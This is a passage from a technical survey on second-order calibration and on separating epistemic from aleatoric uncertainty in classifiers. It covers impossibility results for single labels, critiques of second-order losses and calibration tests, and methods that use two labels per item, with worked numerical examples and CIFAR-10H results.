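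Barber proved that any such interval must also contain the new item's label, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem applies when each individual input has probability zero, so that inputs essentially never repeat. The intervals are therefore wide unless the label is nearly certain. When f*(x) is the same for every input, the smallest possible average length of a 90% interval is as follows.

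| f*(x) | Smallest average length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |

These lengths do not depend on n, so they are the same for a hundred items as for a billion. At f*(x) = 0.5, the best procedure returns the whole interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. Barber also constructed an algorithm whose average length approaches the bound whenever f*(x) can be learned from enough data, so the bound is tight.

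Suppose f*(x) = 0.5 for every input in one world, while in another a coin toss has fixed each input's label in advance, so f*(x) is always 0 or 1. As long as no input repeats, the data have the same distribution in both worlds. An algorithm that must cover 0 or 1 in the fixed world therefore has to do so in the other world too. Barber's proof makes this precise with a list of M inputs with hidden probabilities. The chance that a sample of n items and one new input contains a repeat is at most about n²/M, which approaches zero as the list gets longer. The argument no longer works with a second label for the same input, because the two labels always agree in the fixed world but can differ in the other.

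Single labels can't give a useful upper bound on grouping loss without further assumptions, because they never rule out the fixed world. In that world, a group with average c has the largest possible grouping loss, c(1 − c).

Barber's theorem limits what we can certify, but a model may still predict well. If f*(x) changes gradually from one input to the next, a model can learn it accurately from the labels of nearby inputs. Even then, the error of a nearest-neighbour method with d input features shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), so with ten features it takes about 4,000 times as much data to halve the error. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that f*(x) changes gradually, which we cannot confirm from the data.

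### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

Some methods try to solve the problem by having the model predict a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. Such a second-order predictor should put all its weight on 0.5 for the ambiguous group, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the clear-cut group. Evidential deep learning, for example, trains a network to output the parameters of such a distribution, using data with one label per item.

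Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, studied the losses that these methods use. The simplest draws a probability p from the reported distribution and averages its loss on the observed label y. For squared error, if the reported distribution has mean m and variance v, the average is

E[(p − y)²] = (m − y)² + v.

The variance can only increase the loss, so the best report has zero variance. Bengs and colleagues proved that the same is true for any convex loss, including log loss. After only ten tosses of a coin, the trained model already puts all its probability on a single value for the coin's bias.

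The usual remedy is a penalty, weighted by λ, on reports that differ from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues showed that the model still reports certainty if λ is too small, and that its report never converges to the true probability if λ is too large, however much data it has. Their theorems do not cover every value in between, but in their simulations the reported uncertainty came mainly from λ, which the researcher sets. They measured the spread of the report by its entropy, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. The results were nearly the same for a coin with a 5% chance of heads.

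A better loss would not solve the problem, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a learner believes that f*(x) follows a distribution Q with mean m. If it reports R, its expected loss is

(1 − m) L(R, 0) + m L(R, 1).

The expected loss depends on Q only through its mean. A learner who thinks all the scans are ambiguous therefore has the same expected loss for every report as one who thinks they are an even mix of clear cases. No loss on single labels can make the honest report the unique best choice for both learners.

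Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) state a stronger theorem in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They conclude that for two broad types of loss, which they say do not cover all cases, an honest report can't even be guaranteed to tie for best. This is slightly too strong as stated, because with two classes the squared error of the reported mean, (m − y)², meets one of their conditions and an honest report does tie for best. But that loss doesn't depend on the spread, so it gives the learner no reason to report the spread correctly.

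Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data, since learning a distribution over probabilities would require observing probabilities, and a dataset contains only labels. They add that such observations "cannot exist even in principle", because f*(x) is a fixed number for each x. This is true of a belief about one input, but the spread of f*(x) across a group of inputs is a fact about the world, and repeated labels give evidence about it.

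### Why ensembles and Bayesian models need assumptions

Ensembles and Bayesian models get their spread from disagreement between models. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement about an input measures epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over possible models and updates it with the data, and its spread is how much the remaining plausible models disagree. In both cases, the spread depends on the prior, the type of model and the training procedure. Neither method has to learn the spread by minimising a loss on it, so the results on second-order losses do not apply directly.

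Ahdritz and colleagues explain that in the Bayesian approach, the plausible models are guaranteed to concentrate around f* given enough data, provided that the set of models considered contains f* and the computation is feasible. It is often impossible to check whether the set contains f*, and if it does not, it is unclear what the reported uncertainty means.

Suppose ten networks of the same design all miss the feature that separates the two kinds of clear-cut scan. Each predicts 0.5, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero, although all the uncertainty is epistemic. An ensemble can also overestimate epistemic uncertainty, if its members disagree about scans that really are ambiguous. Single labels may show that some members are miscalibrated, but they can't show that the amount of disagreement matches the spread of f*(x).

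### Hoarau's epistemic calibration

Two recent papers propose checks on reported epistemic uncertainty that need only one label per item. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a second-order predictor epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same reported distribution, the observed frequency r of label 1 equals the distribution's mean. He shows that this holds exactly when the reported variance v equals the average squared distance between r and a probability p drawn from the reported distribution.

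That sounds like a test of the variance, but the proof shows otherwise. With m as the reported mean, the average squared distance is

E[(p − r)²] = (m − r)² + v.

Setting this equal to v cancels the variance and leaves m = r. In the X-ray example, a predictor that reports the same distribution, with mean 0.5, for every scan meets this condition whatever the distribution's spread, because the observed frequency is 0.5.

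| Reported distribution | Reported variance | Average squared distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three reports pass in both groups, although the true variance of f*(x) is 0 in the ambiguous group and 0.25 in the clear-cut one. The condition compares the reported distribution with the group's average, not with f*(x), so it can't verify the spread.

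Hoarau's condition is stricter than ordinary calibration of the mean. It also requires that, once we know the reported mean, the reported variance gives no further information about the label. Suppose a model reports a mean of 0.5 for all scans, with a high variance for half of them and a low variance for the rest. If 70% of the high-variance scans and 30% of the low-variance ones need a cast, the mean is calibrated overall, but the condition fails.

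Hoarau measures violations with the expected epistemic calibration error, which sorts inputs into bins by the predictions of all ensemble members together. By the identity above, it estimates the average of (m − r)², a squared calibration error. In one experiment with random forests on artificial data, it fell from 0.07 with ten training items to 0.007 with more than fifty. Apart from the effects of binning, these figures correspond to typical gaps between mean and frequency of about 0.26 and 0.08. Hoarau also compared methods on CIFAR-10. Random forests did worst among the methods suited to the framework, while two dropout methods, which randomly switch off parts of a network, did well. The ranking shows how well calibrated the methods' means are, but not which method gives the right spread.

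### A calibration test for sets of predictors

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, start from several models, such as the members of an ensemble. For each input x, they take the set of all weighted averages of the models' predictions, with weights that can vary from input to input. With two classes, this set is the interval between the lowest and highest prediction. They call these sets valid if, for every x, the set contains f*(x).

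Checking validity directly would require f*(x) or many labels for the same input, so they test a weaker property, which is whether some choice of weights gives a calibrated predictor. If the set is valid, one choice of weights gives f* itself, which is calibrated. So if no choice gives a calibrated predictor, the set must miss f*(x) for some inputs.

The test has four steps:

1. Train a small network on separate data to choose the weights, using a proper scoring rule plus a penalty for miscalibration.
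2. Combine the members' predictions on the test set with these weights and compute the calibration error.
3. Resample the test inputs many times, draw new labels from the combined predictions each time, and recompute the error. This gives the range of errors to expect if the combination is calibrated.
4. Reject the set if the actual error is above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

In simulations with known probabilities, the test wrongly rejected good sets about as often as intended. It sometimes did so more often when the network had not found the best weights, which could also cause a rejection on real data.

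Jürgens and colleagues applied the test to sets of ten predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it did not reject a dropout version of ResNet-18 that was right only 51% of the time, but it did reject a dropout version of VGG-19 that was right 90% of the time. Accuracy does not determine calibration, and even an accurate model can be overconfident. The result also depends on the choice of calibration error. For an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, the p-value was 1.00 with an error based on Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.00 with one based on squared differences.

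Passing the test does not show that a set is valid. Suppose one model predicts 0.4 for every X-ray in the group and another predicts 0.6. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.5, which is calibrated, so the set should pass whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut. In the clear-cut group, however, f*(x) is always 0 or 1, and the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 never contains it. The test also can't detect needlessly wide sets. If one model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, the interval between them contains every possible f*(x), so the set is valid but gives no information about any scan.

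## Second-order calibration from two labels per item

Single labels leave the variance of f*(x) within a group undetermined. With two independent labels per item, we can estimate this variance because it equals the covariance between the two labels.

### The covariance of two labels

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two labels for the same input, coded 0 or 1, and let c be the average of f*(x) over a group. The product Y₁Y₂ is 1 only if both labels are 1. Since the labels are independent once we know the input, this has probability f*(x) × f*(x). Averaging over the group gives

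E[Y₁Y₂] = E[f*(x)²].

Each label on its own has mean c, so the covariance is

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − c² = E[f*(x)²] − c² = Var(f*(x)).

The derivation assumes nothing about f* or the inputs. Each item contributes one product, 0 or 1, and the derivation uses the average of these products over the group. It therefore doesn't need to estimate f*(x) for any single item, which would be impossible from two labels.

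The variance of a single label in the group is c(1 − c), and it splits into two parts:

c(1 − c) = E[f*(x)(1 − f*(x))] + Var(f*(x)).

The first term on the right is the irreducible loss, or label noise, and the second is the grouping loss. Pairs also give the label noise directly. Two labels for x disagree with probability 2f*(x)(1 − f*(x)), so the label noise is half the rate of disagreement.

### An example with 1,000 items

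Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for 1,000 items, and each item has two labels. The table compares the observed label pairs with those we would expect in two extreme cases.

| Pair of labels | Observed | Expected if f*(x) = 0.7 for every item | Expected if f*(x) is always 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 550 | 490 | 700 |
| Split | 300 | 420 | 0 |
| Both negative | 150 | 90 | 300 |

Of the 2,000 labels, 1,400 are positive, so the mean is 0.70 and the model is calibrated on this group. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two labels disagree on 30% of the items, so the label noise is half that, or 0.15. Both labels are positive on 55% of the items, so the variance of f*(x) is 0.55 − 0.7² = 0.06. The two parts add up to the total variance of 0.21.

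Ignoring sampling error, about 29% of the model's uncertainty in this group is epistemic. A better model could reduce the squared error on these items from 0.21 to 0.15 at best.

### Johnson and colleagues' definition and theorem

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, for some grouping of the inputs, it gives each input the mean and variance of f*(x) over that input's group. In the example, the model must give a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.06. Unlike Hoarau's similarly named condition, this definition compares the model's variance with the spread of f*(x) itself.

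With more than two classes, the model outputs a covariance matrix. The diagonal entry for "cat" is the variance of the probability of "cat" across the group. The entry for "cat" and "dog" is negative if images with a higher probability of "cat" tend to have a lower probability of "dog".

Nobody can check this definition directly, because f*(x) is unobserved. The paper's main theorem shows that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels, which can be observed. Each pair counts as a single label with K² possible values, where K is the number of classes, and the model predicts a probability for each value.

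The proof extends the covariance identity to several classes. For classes y and z, f*_y(x) and f*_z(x) are the true conditional probabilities. A calibrated pair model gives the pair (y, z) the average of f*_y(x) × f*_z(x) over the group. Adding these averages over all z gives the average of f*_y(x), since the probabilities for one input add up to 1. Subtracting the product of the averages for y and z from the pair probability gives the covariance of f*_y(x) and f*_z(x). Adding the product back to the covariance recovers the pair probability. Each second-order calibrated model therefore corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair model. In the example, a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.06 correspond to probabilities of 0.55 for two positives, 0.15 for each order of a split pair, and 0.15 for two negatives.

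The theorem means that methods for ordinary calibration can also produce second-order calibration, once each input has two labels.

### Training a model on pairs

In the paper, the network is trained with ordinary log loss on pairs of labels. For each input, it outputs a probability for every pair of classes. As with single labels, the true distribution minimises the expected loss.

This avoids the obstacle that Bengs and colleagues found for losses on single labels. In the X-ray example, a model that cannot tell the clear-cut scans apart should predict 00 and 11 with probability 0.5 each. Its log loss is 0.693, compared with 1.386 if it gives all four pairs a probability of 0.25. For the ambiguous scans, equal probabilities for all four pairs are best, and a model that rules out split pairs has an infinite loss if any scan's two labels disagree. With single labels, the two predictions would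 have the same loss in both groups.

A network with one free output per pair can produce tables of probabilities that no calibrated model would. The order of the labels carries no information, so the table must be symmetric. It must also be positive semidefinite, meaning it implies a nonnegative variance for every weighted combination of the class probabilities. Johnson and colleagues built the symmetry into the output layer. They added a penalty on the table's negative eigenvalues because their networks sometimes overfitted and gave negative variances.

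With two classes, the network needs only two outputs, the probability μ of a positive label and the correlation ρ between the two labels. The probability of two positives is

ρμ + (1 − ρ)μ².

The two labels are distributed as if the second were a copy of the first with probability ρ and an independent draw otherwise. Since ρ is the covariance divided by the total variance, it is also the epistemic share of the uncertainty. In the example, ρ is 0.06/0.21, or about 0.286.

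### Cheating and the cheat-corrected variance

The paper's title, *Experts Don't Cheat*, refers to another way of interpreting the covariance. A student can benefit from looking at a neighbour's answer only if they don't already know it. Johnson and colleagues let the model "cheat" by giving it one label while it predicts the other.

In the example, the first label gives information about f*(x) that the model lacks. The probability that the second label is positive rises from 0.7 to 0.55/0.70 = 0.786 after a positive first label and falls to 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 after a negative one. If f*(x) were 0.7 for every item in the group, this probability would stay at 0.7 whatever the first label was.

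The cheat-corrected variance for a class y is

V(y | x) = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)],

where p(y | x) is the predicted probability of y and p(y | y, x) is the predicted probability that the second label is y if the first one was. For the positive class in the example, this is 0.7 × (0.786 − 0.7) = 0.06. It is the covariance written in another form.

Using the formula on a new input requires no labels. One computes the model's probability for y, then supplies y as the first label and computes the probability again. Repeated labels are needed only to train and check the model.

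### An interval for f*(x)

Once we have a mean and a variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval. For any random quantity, the probability of being at least √(variance/β) away from the mean is at most β. Applied to f*(x) within a group, this means that for at least a share 1 − β of the items,

|f*(x) − p(x)| < √(V(x)/β).

The inequality holds if the pair model is calibrated. Johnson and colleagues also give a version for miscalibrated models, which uses held-out pairs. Barber's impossibility result does not apply because it assumes one label per input. If f*(x) is 0.5 for every item and the model correctly reports a variance of zero, the interval has zero width.

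In the example with 1,000 items, the intervals are very wide.

| Items covered, at least | Half-width | Interval for f*(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.21 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.10 | 0 to 1 |

At 95%, the interval excludes nothing. A cleverer inequality would not help, because very different mixtures have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.06. Each of these three would produce the same 550, 300 and 150 pairs:

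- half the items at 0.455 and half at 0.945
- 60% at 0.5 and 40% at 1
- 11% at 0 and 89% at 0.786

A 95% interval that is valid for all three must contain 0, since 11% of the items may have that value, and 1, since 40% may have that one. It therefore covers the whole range. Only more labels per item or further assumptions could narrow it.

Cantelli's one-sided inequality gives a slightly better lower bound, with f*(x) above 0.28 for at least 75% of the items, compared with 0.21 from the two-sided interval. A 95% interval of ±0.1 requires a variance of at most 0.0005. At a prediction of 0.7, that means an average of at most 490.5 double positives per 1,000 items, compared with 490 at zero variance, so the interval is informative only where the model is already almost exactly right. The variance is more useful as an average, because it is exactly the model's mean squared distance from f*(x).

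The coverage also applies to the group as a whole. For a particular item, f*(x) is a fixed number, either inside the interval or outside it, and a 95% interval may miss f*(x) for 5% of the items in the group.

### The experiment on CIFAR-10H

The first test on real labels used CIFAR-10H. Because this dataset is small, Johnson and colleagues first trained their networks on CIFAR-10N, drawing two of each image's three labels at each step. They then trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10H images, again with two random labels per image at each step, and tested on the other 5,000. They chose settings such as the learning rate by how well the predictions matched the annotators' labels, not by second-order calibration.

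They trained two pair models. One was an ordinary wide residual network, a common design for images. The other used SNGP, a modified version of the network that makes its outputs more sensitive to the distance between inputs. The other methods in the comparison received the same labels as separate examples:

- The ensemble consisted of eight networks and reported the variance of their predictions.
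- SNGP covariance used the modified network with an approximate Bayesian calculation of the variance.
- Epinet attached a small network with a random input and measured how much the predictions changed with that input.
- Evidential deep learning reported a distribution over probabilities.
- The naive method reported p(1 − p), as if all uncertainty were epistemic.

The main measure was the second-order calibration error (ECE-2). For each image and class, they used the image's labels to estimate the squared difference between the prediction and f*(x). They sorted these estimates by reported variance into 100 equal bins, then averaged the gap between each bin's average reported variance and its average squared difference. They multiplied the result by the number of classes.

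Squaring the difference between the prediction and the observed share of labels would have counted sampling noise as model error. For a class that half of 50 annotators choose, the noise adds about 0.005 to the squared error. Johnson and colleagues avoided this by using the pair identity to estimate f*(x)² as the share of pairs of different annotators who both chose the class.

In a harder version of the task, the researchers added label noise by splitting each class into three subclasses and assigning labels among them at random, in fixed proportions. They also made the images harder to learn by rearranging the pixels in the centre of every image according to one fixed pattern. The rearrangement is reversible, so it leaves f*(x) unchanged, and any uncertainty it adds is epistemic.

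All figures in the table are averages over eight training runs, summed over classes.

| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | ECE-2 | Reported variance (harder) | Squared error (harder) | ECE-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.682 | 0.161 | 0.521 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
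| SNGP covariance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

The two pair models had the lowest errors on both versions. The fairest comparison is between the two SNGP methods, which share an architecture and were trained on the same labels. Training on pairs cut the ECE-2 from 0.048 to 0.009, while accuracy stayed at 94.9%. The ordinary pair network did less well than the SNGP pair model, and its estimate of its own squared error was about a quarter too low.

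The ensemble's reported variance was 0.014 on both versions, although its squared error nearly tripled. Its members' predictions were as close to each other as before, but much further from f*(x). Its ordinary calibration error also stayed at about 0.03, so neither figure reflected the increase in squared error.

Single runs with only one of the changes show that the pair models did not treat label noise as missing knowledge. With the extra classes alone, the SNGP pair model's reported variance fell from 0.054 to 0.032, and its squared error was 0.028. Splitting a class divides its errors into smaller ones, whose squares add up to less. With the rearranged pixels alone, the reported variance rose to 0.280 and the squared error to 0.286. The ensemble's reported variance in that case was 0.028, about a tenth of its squared error of 0.289.

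The experiment gives good evidence that the reported variances have the right size, but the ECE-2 does not measure how well they separate one image from another. The ECE has the same weakness. A model that reported the average squared error for every image and class would have an ECE-2 close to zero without identifying which images it gets wrong.

### Digits of pi

Pairs also work when the output is a sentence instead of one of ten classes, though less reliably. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each with two independent responses. The responses were random true statements about the digit, such as its name, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits appeared more often in the training data, so the model learned them better.

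The researchers wanted to detect false statements, which have f*(x) = 0 here because the training responses were always true. They used the ratio

C(y | x) = p(y | x) / p(y | y, x),

which is 1 if seeing the statement once does not make it more likely the second time. For a calibrated model, the share of inputs in the group with f*(x) = 0 is at most 1 − C. In the example with 1,000 items, C is 0.7/0.786 = 0.891, which gives a limit of 11%. The mixture with 11% of its items at 0 reaches this limit exactly.

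For digit 236, which the model had learned, the statement "It's eight" had a C of 0.99. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, C was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.25 for "Sure, that's six". The ideal values would be about 0.5 and 0.1 if the model had no information about the digit. Across 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C. Filtering by C removed false statements at least as well as filtering by the model's probability or by agreement between samples.

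C should never exceed 1, but the calibration was imperfect, and C was above 10,000 for some malformed statements. In these cases, the model had produced a mistake by chance and then gave the same mistake a much lower probability the second time. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting statements whose C is far from 1 in either direction. The task suits the method unusually well because the wording of the responses doesn't depend on the digit. In ordinary text, C would also fall when the model is uncertain about the usual style of an answer, so the limit on false statements would be looser.

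### Later work on pairs and larger snapshots

Ahdritz and colleagues extended the method to larger snapshots. They proved that two labels per item are enough to split uncertainty measured by variance, as when 0.21 was divided into 0.15 and 0.06. More labels show more of the mixture's shape, and three per item would begin to distinguish the three mixtures listed above.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, stay with two labels and two classes. For a model that reports a mean m and a variance σ², they define the second-order calibration error as the average over groups of

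|E[Y] − m| + |E[Y₁Y₂] − (m² + σ²)|.

If a model reports a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.01 for the 1,000 items, the first term is zero and the second is |0.55 − 0.50| = 0.05. Both terms involve only observable labels, so held-out pairs can be used to estimate the error and correct the model's output.

### When the two labels are not independent

All these results require the two labels to be independent once we know the input. Suppose instead that both labels share some influence Z, such as the annotator who gave them. Let g(x, Z) be the probability of a positive label given the input and the influence, so that f*(x) is the average of g(x, Z) over Z. If the labels are independent given both x and Z, the probability of two positives for an input is

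E[g(x, Z)² | x] = f*(x)² + Var(g(x, Z) | x).

The covariance within a group becomes

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(f*(x)) + E[Var(g(x, Z) | x)].

The additional term is never negative, so a shared influence of this kind makes the epistemic uncertainty look larger than it is.

Suppose half of all doctors order a cast for an ambiguous scan with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Then f*(x) is 0.5 for every scan, and a model that predicts 0.5 is right. If two randomly chosen doctors label each scan, the covariance of the two labels is zero. If one randomly chosen doctor labels each scan twice, the covariance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the scans appear to differ in ways the model doesn't capture.

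The extreme case is an annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it. The two labels then always agree, the covariance equals the total variance, and all the label noise is counted as epistemic uncertainty. If this happens on a random 20% of the 1,000 items, the covariance rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The expected counts change from 550, 300 and 150 to 580, 240 and 180, and the estimated variance of f*(x) rises from 0.06 to 0.09. This error can't be detected from the pairs alone, because independent labels would produce the same expected counts if the variance really were 0.09.

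Dependence can also lower the estimate. Suppose the target is the distribution of answers from a fixed panel of three doctors, each of whom always gives the same answer to the same scan. Taking two different doctors for each scan makes disagreement too common. If one doctor disagrees with the other two, the two labels differ with probability 2/3, whereas two independent draws from the panel would differ with probability 4/9. With a label noise of 0.15, the rate of disagreement would rise from 30% to 45%, and the estimated variance would fall by 0.075, from 0.06 to −0.015. A clearly negative estimate is a sign that the labels are not independent draws.

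Johnson and colleagues treat shared influences differently, defining the input as whatever information makes the two labels independent, even if the model never receives it. When one doctor labels a scan twice, the input is the scan together with the doctor's identity, which the model lacks. They deliberately used a shared influence in a simulated task in which experts cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always know where the patch is, but the model is given its location only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair share the same patch, so the covariance includes the model's uncertainty about its location, and the model can reject routes that might be unsafe.

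A shared influence is therefore an error if we want to predict the answer of a randomly chosen annotator, but it may not be for other targets.

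## Checking and correcting a model's variance estimate with held-out pairs

A held-out set of items with two labels each is enough to detect errors in a model's variance estimate and correct them without retraining the model. This is useful because training on pairs requires two labels for every training item, and often a model already exists. An ensemble, for example, reports a mean prediction and a variance, but the variance can be far too low. In the CIFAR-10H experiment by Johnson and colleagues, it was about a quarter of the ensemble's actual squared error.

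### The product of two residuals

Let p be the model's prediction for an input x, and let y₁ and y₂ be two labels for x, coded 0 or 1. The residuals are y₁ − p and y₂ − p. Since the labels are independent once we know x, the expected product of the residuals is the product of their expected values:

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) | x] = (f*(x) − p)².

The average product over many items therefore estimates the model's mean squared error against f*(x), even though f*(x) is unobserved. Squaring a single residual would not work, because the expected value of the square also includes the label noise f*(x)(1 − f*(x)).

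The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 items, for a model that predicts 0.7 for every item and for one that predicts 0.8.

| Pair of labels | Items | Product if p = 0.7 | Product if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 550 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Split | 300 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Both negative | 150 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.07 |

When the prediction is 0.7, the model is calibrated, and the average residual product equals the variance of f*(x) found earlier from the covariance of the labels. When the prediction is 0.8, the average also includes the squared calibration error, 0.1² = 0.01. The covariance is 0.06 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the prediction. The residual product also doesn't require grouping items, since each item can have its own p.

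A single product is a very poor estimate of the squared error and can even be negative, so only averages are useful. Like the covariance, the product is usually too large if the same annotator gives both labels.

Lee and Barber (2021) had already used a more general version in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, for inputs with any number of labels. They take the squared difference between p and the average label, then subtract the sample variance of the labels divided by the number of labels. The result equals the average residual product over all pairs of different labels.

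### Intervals for f*(x) from any model

Johnson and colleagues use the residual product to turn a model's reported variances into intervals for f*(x). Their algorithm needs N held-out pairs, a small cutoff ε and a tolerance α, such as 0.05.

1. For each held-out item, compute the prediction p and the reported variance, and raise the variance to ε if it is lower. Call the result v.
2. Compute the score s = (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)/v.
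3. From the N scores, compute an upper confidence limit γ for the mean score, so that the true mean is at most γ with probability at least 1 − α.
4. For a new input, report the interval p ± √(γv/β), where β is the share of inputs that the interval may miss.

The mean score compares the actual squared error with the reported variance. If the variances are correct and above the cutoff, the mean is 1. If a model predicts 0.7 for the 1,000 items but reports a variance of 0.015 instead of 0.06, the mean score is 4, which doubles the width of every interval. A model that overstates its variance has a mean score below 1, so its intervals can become narrower.

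By the coverage theorem, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of held-out pairs, the interval misses f*(x) for at most a fraction β of new inputs. This holds for every β between 0 and 1 and requires no assumptions about the model's accuracy or calibration. The proof applies Markov's inequality to the ratio (f*(x) − p)²/v. A nonnegative quantity exceeds its mean divided by β with probability at most β. We can estimate the mean of this ratio from the residual product without knowing f*(x).

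The cutoff keeps the scores between −1/ε and 1/ε, which makes a confidence limit possible. The simplest limit, from Hoeffding's inequality, is the average score plus

(1/ε) √(2 ln(1/α)/N).

With a million pairs, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.0004, this adds about 6.1 to the average score. Even a model with perfect variances would then have intervals about 2.7 times as wide as necessary. With 10,000 pairs, it adds about 61. A method based on betting strategies gave considerably tighter limits in tests on an artificial problem with one input feature.

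In the same tests, a very low cutoff (ε = 0.000001) made γ extremely large, because the model's estimated variance was almost zero for some inputs on which its prediction was slightly wrong. With ε = 0.25, the highest variance a probability can have, every interval had the same width regardless of the model's variance estimates.

The theorem guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. If 4% of scans come from one hospital, 95% intervals could miss f*(x) for all of those scans and still satisfy the theorem. It also doesn't guarantee 95% coverage among inputs that receive the same prediction. Johnson and colleagues suggest reducing the model's output to a finite number of values and computing a separate γ for each. This gives a guarantee for each value, but leaves fewer held-out pairs for computing each γ.

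### Why Barber's theorem does not apply

These intervals can become arbitrarily narrow, which Barber proved impossible in general with one label per input. The residual product distinguishes the two cases in Barber's argument. If a model predicts 0.5 for every input, the average product is zero when f*(x) is always 0.5, and 0.25 when a coin toss has fixed each input's label in advance. In the first case, γ therefore approaches zero as the number of pairs grows, and the intervals shrink toward 0.5.

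Lee and Barber worked out how many repeats are needed when they occur by chance. Suppose a dataset has n labelled items, drawn from M equally likely inputs. If M is much larger than n², hardly any input appears twice, and valid intervals cannot shrink to zero width. If M is much smaller than n², their width can shrink in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), even when M is larger than n and most inputs never appear in the data. For example, 10,000 draws from a million possible inputs contain about 50 repeated pairs. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when the list of possible inputs is fixed, the average width can go to zero as n grows. Collecting two labels per item guarantees repeats even for photographs that would never recur.

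The intervals can be wide even with a second label. If a model gives the same prediction to inputs with different values of f*(x), more pairs make γ more precise, but the intervals stay wide. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that, without further assumptions, k labels per input can identify only the first k moments of f*(x). The first two moments are the averages of f*(x) and f*(x)². If this conjecture is right, no method can do much better with two labels.

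### Why estimating the error requires bins, smoothness or noise

The algorithm multiplies every variance by the same factor, so it cannot correct a model whose variances are too low for some inputs and too high for others. Ciosek and colleagues instead estimate a separate correction for each pair of reported mean m and variance σ². Among items with the same m and σ², let η₁ be the probability that the first label is 1, and η₂ the probability that both labels are 1. The correct mean is η₁ and the correct variance is η₂ − η₁². In this notation, the second-order calibration error from the previous section is the average of |η₁ − m| + |η₂ − (m² + σ²)|.

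An ensemble rarely outputs exactly the same two numbers twice, so most groups contain only one item. Pooling items with similar outputs works only if η₁ and η₂ change gradually, which is not guaranteed. Suppose the frequency of label 1 alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 for predictions extremely close to 0.7. Any pooled estimate is then near 0.7, so the model looks calibrated even though its calibration error is 0.1.

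Assuming continuity does not help, because a continuous curve can still oscillate too fast for any given dataset to reveal. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the ordinary calibration error cannot be estimated reliably under continuity alone. The newer paper uses a special case to extend this result to the second-order error. If f*(x) is always 0 or 1 and the model reports σ² = m(1 − m), then η₂ equals η₁ and m² + σ² equals m. The second-order error is then exactly twice the ordinary one, so a method that could always estimate it could also estimate the ordinary error, which the proof rules out.

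One solution is to sort the model's reports into bins, and another is to assume a limit on how fast η₁ and η₂ change. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the reports.

### Adding sech noise to the scores

The noise follows the hyperbolic secant, sech(u) = 2/(e^u + e^(−u)), a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the model reports s, the noisy value t has a probability density proportional to

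sech((t − s)/h),

where the bandwidth h sets the size of the noise. The method draws the noisy mean between 0 and 1 and, independently, the noisy variance between 0 and 0.25. Away from the ends of these ranges, the noise has a standard deviation of πh/2, or about 0.025 when h is 1/64.

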